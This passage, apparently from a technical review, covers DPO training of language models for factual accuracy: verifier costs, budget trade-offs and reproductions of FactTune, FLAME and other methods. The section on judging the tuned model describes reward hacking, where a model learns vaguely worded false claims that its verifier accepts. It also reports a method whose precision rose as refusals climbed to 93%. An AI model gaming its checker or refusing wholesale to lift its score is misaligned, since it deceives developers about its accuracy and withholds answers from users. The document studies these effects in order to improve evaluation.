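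The same tools save much less on a fixed set of pairs. Building the checklist requires verifying eight answers per prompt, which already gives a developer nearly everything needed to rank those answers directly. The preparation is worthwhile if the developer samples more answers later, for example after a first round of DPO.

On LongFact prompts, as described earlier, DPO worked better with the cheaper pairs, ranked by the checklist and truth model, than with pairs ranked by FActScore. Two other tests gave the same ranking. The cheaper pairs raised the 14-billion-parameter model's FActScore from 48.7% to 54.9%, compared with 53.0% for the FActScore pairs. On a set of prompts based on Wikipedia articles, precision was 0.532 before DPO, 0.538 with the FActScore pairs and 0.584 with the cheaper ones. Each result comes from one training run. The final tests used the same 72B verifier as the data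 preparation, and some also used the same copy of Wikipedia, so they would miss errors that the verifier or that copy introduced into the labels.

A developer can avoid retrieval by ranking answers according to the model's own confidence in their claims. This requires only extra model calls and works for subjects without a good knowledge source, but it can't detect false claims to which the model assigns high confidence.

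### Which savings have been tried on a tuned model

| Way of saving | Verifier accuracy | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel VeriScore with a 70B model | audits cover other versions of VeriScore | Chen and colleagues' DPO and online models improved |
| Extraction and verification in one call | agreement with VeriScore, 401 claims read by a person | no results |
| Grouped claims and fewer searches | two labeled test sets | no results |
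| Small fine-tuned verifier | tested against human labels | FactTune and FLAME improved |
| One retrieval per prompt | FLAME's ranking test | FLAME and Binary RAR improved, without a comparison to search per claim |
| Checklist and truth model | 3,000 labeled claims for the truth model | compared directly with FActScore labels |

Only the last row directly compares models tuned on cheap labels with models tuned on expensive ones. For VeriFastScore and EAVer, a developer has to infer the effect on training from the verifier's errors. A developer could measure that effect by labeling the same answers with the cheap and the expensive verifier and training one model on each set of pairs.

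### Spending a fixed budget

Suppose a developer has the budget to check 40,000 answers. Sampling more answers per prompt widens the gap between paired answers and reduces the share of flipped pairs, but it also produces fewer pairs. The next table uses the same example and strict verifiers as before, and again assumes 25 independent claims per answer, 70% of them true. Each prompt yields one pair, made from its best and worst answers. The last two columns multiply the number of pairs by (1 − 2ε)², where ε is the share of flipped pairs. By Chowdhury and colleagues' analysis, the result is roughly how many correctly labeled pairs the noisy set is worth.

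| Answers per prompt | Prompts | Average true gap, example verifier | Flipped, example | Flipped, strict | Worth in clean pairs, example | Worth in clean pairs, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20,000 | 0.08 | 17% | 24% | 7,700 | 4,800 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 0.13 | 8% | 15% | 7,100 | 4,900 |
| 10 | 4,000 | 0.20 | 2% | 7% | 3,700 | 3,000 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 0.24 | 1% | 4% | 1,900 | 1,700 |

By this count, four answers to each of 10,000 prompts are a better use of the budget than ten answers to each of 4,000. Two answers per prompt look about as good as four, but the average gap between the two is only two claims, so most of what separates them is unrelated to accuracy. Four or five answers per prompt is a reasonable start if the developer has enough good prompts, though a highly accurate model needs more answers per prompt.

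Extra prompts are probably worth less than the count suggests. FLAME's biography score barely changed when the number of pairs nearly doubled, although the rule for forming pairs also changed.

If a better verifier costs twice as much per claim, the budget covers only 20,000 answers, or 5,000 pairs at four answers per prompt. With the example verifier, those pairs would be worth about 3,500 clean ones, compared with 4,900 from the strict verifier. When errors are random, the money is therefore better spent on more prompts than on a better verifier.

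The opposite advice applies when the errors are systematic. Each new prompt then adds another label with the same bias, and only a different verifier or knowledge source helps. The audit described earlier costs more than twice as much as all the searches, but it is worth paying for first because it shows whether the errors are systematic.

A developer could also score all ten answers to each prompt with a system that needs fewer searches, such as EAVer, then recheck only the best and worst with full VeriScore. For 4,000 prompts, the first pass takes about 126,000 searches and the second 216,000, together about a third of the 1.08 million needed to run full VeriScore on every answer. The developer keeps a pair only if the recheck confirms the order by a sufficient margin. Errors specific to the first system then rarely reach the training data, although the recheck can't recover a good pair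 that the first pass overlooked.

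## Judging whether the tuned model has improved

If a developer scores the model after DPO with the same pipeline that labeled the pairs, the score could rise because the model makes fewer false claims or because it has learned to write the kind of false claim that the verifier accepts.

### Why the labeling verifier can't be the only judge

Suppose 60% of the untrained model's claims are true, and the verifier accepts 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones. The measured precision is 62%. After training, 60% of the claims are still true, but the model now words its false claims more vaguely and the verifier accepts 40% of them. The measured precision rises to 70%, although the answers are no more accurate.

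*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar effect in online training. With GPT-4o mini as the verifier, the reward rose sharply, while scores from a reference panel of judges improved much less and then leveled off. On HealthBench, an outside medical benchmark, the model peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With a stronger verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, the HealthBench score kept improving until the end of training, reaching 0.316.

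DPO on a fixed set of pairs gives a model fewer chances to find such weaknesses, but the measured improvement still depends on the judge. On VERI-DPO's 20 test patients, the share of contradicted claims fell by 82% according to the verifier that made the labels and by 45% according to GPT-4o.

A developer can correct a biased score with human labels. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends having people label a sample that the judge has also labeled, and estimating the judge's error rates from it. If m is the measured precision, the corrected precision is

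$$p = \frac{m - b}{a - b}$$

This correction only works if a and b come from the model under test. In the example, correcting the tuned model's 0.70 with the untrained model's rates gives 0.71, so the false gain grows from 8 points to 11. The tuned model's own rates (a = 0.9, b = 0.4) give the correct 0.60.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how much the rates can differ between models. When Mistral Large graded answers to biology exam questions, a − b was 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 12B. In one comparison, using the same rates for both models gave a confident result in favor of the less accurate one. Fiedler recommends estimating a − b separately for each model and reporting the difference before trusting any correction.

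### A checklist for the comparison

1. Score the untrained and tuned models on prompts that neither the training nor the choice of settings used. Include some prompts of a different kind, such as medical questions if the training pairs were biographies.
2. Use a different verifier and a different knowledge source from those that made the labels. If Wikipedia supplied the evidence for the labels, use web search for the test. Score the answers with the labeling pipeline too, because a much larger gain there suggests that the model has learned its quirks.
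3. Report supported claims, unsupported claims and refusals next to precision, along with a comparison of general helpfulness. KnowRL, a method for short factual questions that rewards refusing over answering wrongly, shows why. When Amatya and colleagues tested its released model on 500 questions, accuracy on attempted questions rose from 2.0% to 5.7%. But the share of refusals rose from 10% to 93%, and the number of correct answers fell from nine to two.
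4. Compare the two models prompt by prompt, since some subjects are harder than others for both.
5. Sample several answers to each prompt, and score both models in the same session. Don't compare a new score with a published one. Amatya and colleagues used a version of LongFact regenerated in 2026, and the same model's score differed by about 19 points from its score on the 2024 version.
6. Have people label claims from both models without knowing which model wrote them.

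Comparing the two models' scores prompt by prompt can make a small gain detectable. Suppose each model's precision varies between biographies with a standard deviation of 0.25, and the two models' scores for the same person have a correlation of 0.7. With 183 people, a comparison that ignores the pairing can't distinguish gains below about 5 points from chance. A paired comparison lowers that threshold to about 3 points.

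*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that pairing, combined with less randomness in the models' answers, reduced noise several-fold. In paired comparisons, the randomness of the answers typically added more noise than the choice of questions, so sampling more answers to the same prompts is often a good use of a test budget.

A human audit is more useful for finding bias than for measuring a small gain. With 300 labeled claims from each model and about 60% of them true, the difference in precision is uncertain by about 8 points either way, and by more if errors cluster within answers. A sample of this size is enough to confirm a gain of 20 points but not a gain of 3 points. At $7.50 per claim, the labels would cost about $4,500.

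### FactTune's results

Tian and colleagues labeled pairs in two ways and compared the resulting models. The retrieval-based labels came from FActScore. For the confidence-based labels, GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, such as what year the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. Llama-1 7B then answered each question 20 times, and answers with the same meaning formed a group.

If 70% of the answers are 1955 and 30% are 1953, the maximum-confidence score is 0.7, the share of the largest group, and the expected-confidence score is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. Neither score depends on which year the biography gave. A biography's overall score is the average over its claims, so these labels favor biographies that cover things the model is sure of, whether or not the claims are true.

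The table shows results for Llama-2 7B on 125 people and 100 medical conditions that were not in the training data. These results come from the version published at ICLR in 2024. The first release, in 2023, had fewer test subjects and slightly different figures, including a rise from 70.1% to 89.5% on biographies.

| Training | Biographies, precision | Correct claims | Wrong claims | Medical, precision | Correct claims | Wrong claims |
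|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 68.7% | 13.5 | 6.5 | 62.7% | 10.7 | 6.2 |
| Meta's chat version | 77.4% | 21.4 | 6.3 | 61.9% | 9.6 | 6.7 |
| DPO, retrieval-based labels | 88.0% | 19.3 | 2.8 | 80.9% | 13.3 | 3.0 |
| DPO, maximum confidence | 78.3% | 11.7 | 3.5 | 70.6% | 12.9 | 5.3 |
| DPO, expected confidence | 79.7% | 12.7 | 3.7 | 71.0% | 12.8 | 5.2 |

In biographies, 12.0% of the claims made by the model tuned on retrieval-based labels were wrong, compared with 22.6% for Meta's chat version. That is a 47% reduction, although the figure in the abstract is 53%. On medical questions, the reduction was 50%.

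Training on retrieval-based labels also gave higher precision and more correct claims than training on confidence-based ones on both tasks. Some of that advantage may come from using FActScore both to make the retrieval-based labels and to score the results. The confidence-based models did not train on FActScore labels, so their gains of 8 to 11 points over supervised fine-tuning are more independent evidence that training on preference pairs can reduce errors.

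Llama-1 models tuned on maximum-confidence labels and on retrieval-based labels had nearly the same precision on biographies (81.9% and 81.2%), but the confidence-based model made only 9.7 correct claims per biography, compared with 14.5 for the retrieval-based model.

Tuning on retrieval-based labels made the model's answers less fluent. GPT-4 compared 100 answers from each tuned model with the supervised model's answers. It judged the retrieval-based model's answers more fluent in only 33% of cases, compared with 75% for the maximum-confidence model and 80% for the expected-confidence model.

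The gains were also much smaller when training started from Llama-2-Chat, which Meta had already tuned on human preferences. Training on retrieval-based labels raised its precision from 77.4% to 82.1% on biographies and from 61.9% to 66.7% on medical questions. When Tian and colleagues trained the model on one task and tested it on the other, precision rose by only about two points.

They also paid people recruited online to check 25 answers from each of two Llama-1 models. For each answer, the raters used an assigned Wikipedia article to count all the facts and the incorrect ones.

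| Task | Judge | Before DPO | After DPO | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | people | 58.2% | 84.6% | 26 |
| Biographies | FActScore | 66.9% | 92.1% | 25 |
| Medical questions | people | 66.2% | 83.8% | 18 |
| Medical questions | FActScore | 53.4% | 80.6% | 27 |

Human raters confirmed a large improvement on both tasks. On biographies, FActScore's scores were eight or nine points above the raters' both before and after training, so the bias barely affected the measured gain. On medical answers, its score was 13 points below theirs before training and three points below afterward, which exaggerated the gain. Some of this shift may be chance, since there were only 25 answers, but such shifts make it unsafe to apply the same correction to scores from before and after training. The raters relied on Wikipedia, as the labels had, so their check can catch the verifier's errors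 but not gaps in Wikipedia.

### FLAME's gain and its reproduction

Lin and colleagues reported a FActScore of 47.9 for FLAME on 183 biographies, 5.6 points above standard tuning, with no loss of helpfulness. Amatya and colleagues rebuilt the method at the same size, 70 billion parameters. Lin's team had not released its code or reward models, so they used open substitutes. They also replaced the retired helpfulness judge with a newer GPT-4 model. The win rates below are against the model trained with standard supervised fine-tuning and standard DPO.

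| Training of Llama-2 70B | FActScore, published | FActScore, reproduced | Win rate, published | Win rate, reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard supervised fine-tuning | 44.7 | 53.9 | 27.1% | 26.1% |
| Standard fine-tuning and standard DPO | 42.3 | 51.6 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Factuality-aware supervised fine-tuning | 49.5 | 54.6 | 29.1% | 19.3% |
| FLAME, both stages factuality-aware | 47.9 | 54.2 | 51.2% | 37.7% |

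The factuality gain in the replication was 2.6 points, about half the published 5.6. If scores vary as in the earlier calculation, a gain of 2.6 points on 183 biographies is just within the range expected from chance. On fact-based instructions from AlpacaEval, the gain was 2.5 points, compared with 7.1 in the original. On FAVA, another set of fact-seeking prompts, the replication found a loss of 0.6 points, compared with a published gain of 6.0.

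The reproduction did not support the claim about helpfulness. FLAME won only 37.7% of comparisons with the standard model, and adjusting for answer length raised this to 38.6%. The cause is unclear. The drop began in the supervised stage, where the reproduction left out some of the original training data. The substitute reward models and the newer judge may also have contributed.

Both sets of experiments suggest that FLAME mostly limits the damage from standard tuning. In each, the score fell slightly during factuality-aware DPO. In the original experiments, the pretrained model scored 53.1 with five worked examples in its prompt, higher than any of the tuned models. The factuality pairs produced only part of the published gain, since replacing just the supervised stage raised the score from 42.3 to 46.3, and adding the pairs raised it to 47.9.

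### Five methods on one model

In the main experiment of the October 2026 study, Amatya and colleagues used five methods to train the same model, Llama-3.1 8B Instruct. FLAME and FactAlign train offline on answers that a claim-checking pipeline has scored. KnowRL, FAITH and Chen and colleagues' method use online reinforcement learning. The researchers used one VeriScore setup to score answers to 495 biography prompts and to Alpaca-Fact, a set of 253 fact-based instructions. GPT-4o graded short answers to 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, and 817 from TruthfulQA.

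| Method | Training | Biographies, precision | Supported claims | Alpaca-Fact, precision | Supported claims | TruthfulQA, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | none | 0.351 | 12.0 | 0.618 | 19.9 | 41.6% |
| FLAME | offline, DPO | 0.338 | 10.6 | 0.621 | 18.2 | 42.4% |
| FactAlign | offline, KTO | 0.343 | 11.7 | 0.598 | 18.1 | 43.5% |
| KnowRL | online | 0.281 | 11.3 | 0.582 | 20.8 | 40.3% |
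| Chen and colleagues | online | 0.342 | 10.1 | 0.624 | 17.6 | 23.1% |
| FAITH | online | 0.374 | 0.4 | 0.101 | 0.1 | 17.0% |

No method gained substantially over the untrained model. FAITH has higher precision on biographies because its answers are about one sentence long. With irrelevant claims removed, Chen and colleagues' method had a significantly higher F1@K on biographies, but only by 0.017, and that gain depended on the choice of K.

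On SimpleQA, FLAME's accuracy on attempted questions rose from 18.1% to 21.5%. It also declined more questions, and the number of correct answers out of 1,000 fell from 34 to 32.

The offline methods did about as well as the online ones. Amatya and colleagues also scored four of the models after supervised fine-tuning alone, to separate the effect of each stage. The DPO or reinforcement learning that followed changed precision on long answers by less than three points, and none of the changes was significant. FLAME's precision on biographies, for example, was 0.334 before DPO and 0.338 after it.

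VeriScore wrongly rejected many claims in the human audit and gives credit for filler, and the ranking of the models changed when Wikipedia replaced web search. VeriScore could therefore miss a modest real gain, but a gain of 20 points should have been visible.

### Where the results conflict

The October study used smaller training budgets than the original papers. It trained low-rank adapters instead of all the weights in the preference and reinforcement learning stages, and it trained each method once. In the shortened online run for the method of Chen and colleagues, the average reward barely changed, so the result doesn't rule out the published gain.

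Short training doesn't explain everything, however. In the original work, the supervised stage alone raised the model's precision on biographies from 25.9% to 36.5%, but in the reproduction, precision stayed at about 35% after the same stage. Both teams started from the same model and scored with VeriScore, yet their baselines differ by about nine points. Different test prompts and scoring setups may account for that gap, but the reproduction does not show why the supervised stage didn't help.

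The test of FLAME on the 8B model also departed from the method's main principle, which is to train a model on its own answers. The supervised stage used answers written by Llama-2 70B and by people, so the result is weak evidence of how well FLAME would work with the 8B model's own answers.

FactAlign's results are also mixed. Its released model scored 2.7 points higher than its starting model, with 19% fewer unsupported claims and 6% more supported ones. The smaller version that the researchers retrained without general preference data got worse.

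FactTune was not among the five methods. The nearest independent test of its recipe is in FLAME's pilot study, which ran DPO on biographies the model wrote itself. DPO raised precision there by only 3.7 points over supervised fine-tuning, compared with 19.3 for FactTune's Llama-2. The choice of people probably explains much of this difference. FactTune used well-known people, whereas the pilot included people of varied fame, and the model got most claims about them wrong. Ranking a model's own answers helps less when few of them contain the right facts.

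FactTune's results therefore support using retrieval-based pairs for a narrow task on well-documented subjects, at least with 7B models of that period. They don't show that the same pairs would make a general assistant more accurate. The October study suggests that a developer who applies one of the five published recipes to a newer chat model on a small budget should not expect a visible gain. It does not show that preference pairs from checked claims fail, because it tested only one method that uses such pairs with DPO, and the supervised stage of that test used another model's answers.

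Outsiders have also not tested the strongest published result for DPO on such a chat model. Chen and colleagues gained 23 points in average precision from supervised fine-tuning and length-matched pairs, but they did no human validation and acknowledge that training against one verification system may teach a model that system's quirks. Amatya and colleagues reproduced Chen's online method but not this DPO baseline. The preference pairs are public, so another team could repeat the DPO run on all the weights, with several random seeds and a different verifier, without paying for new labels.
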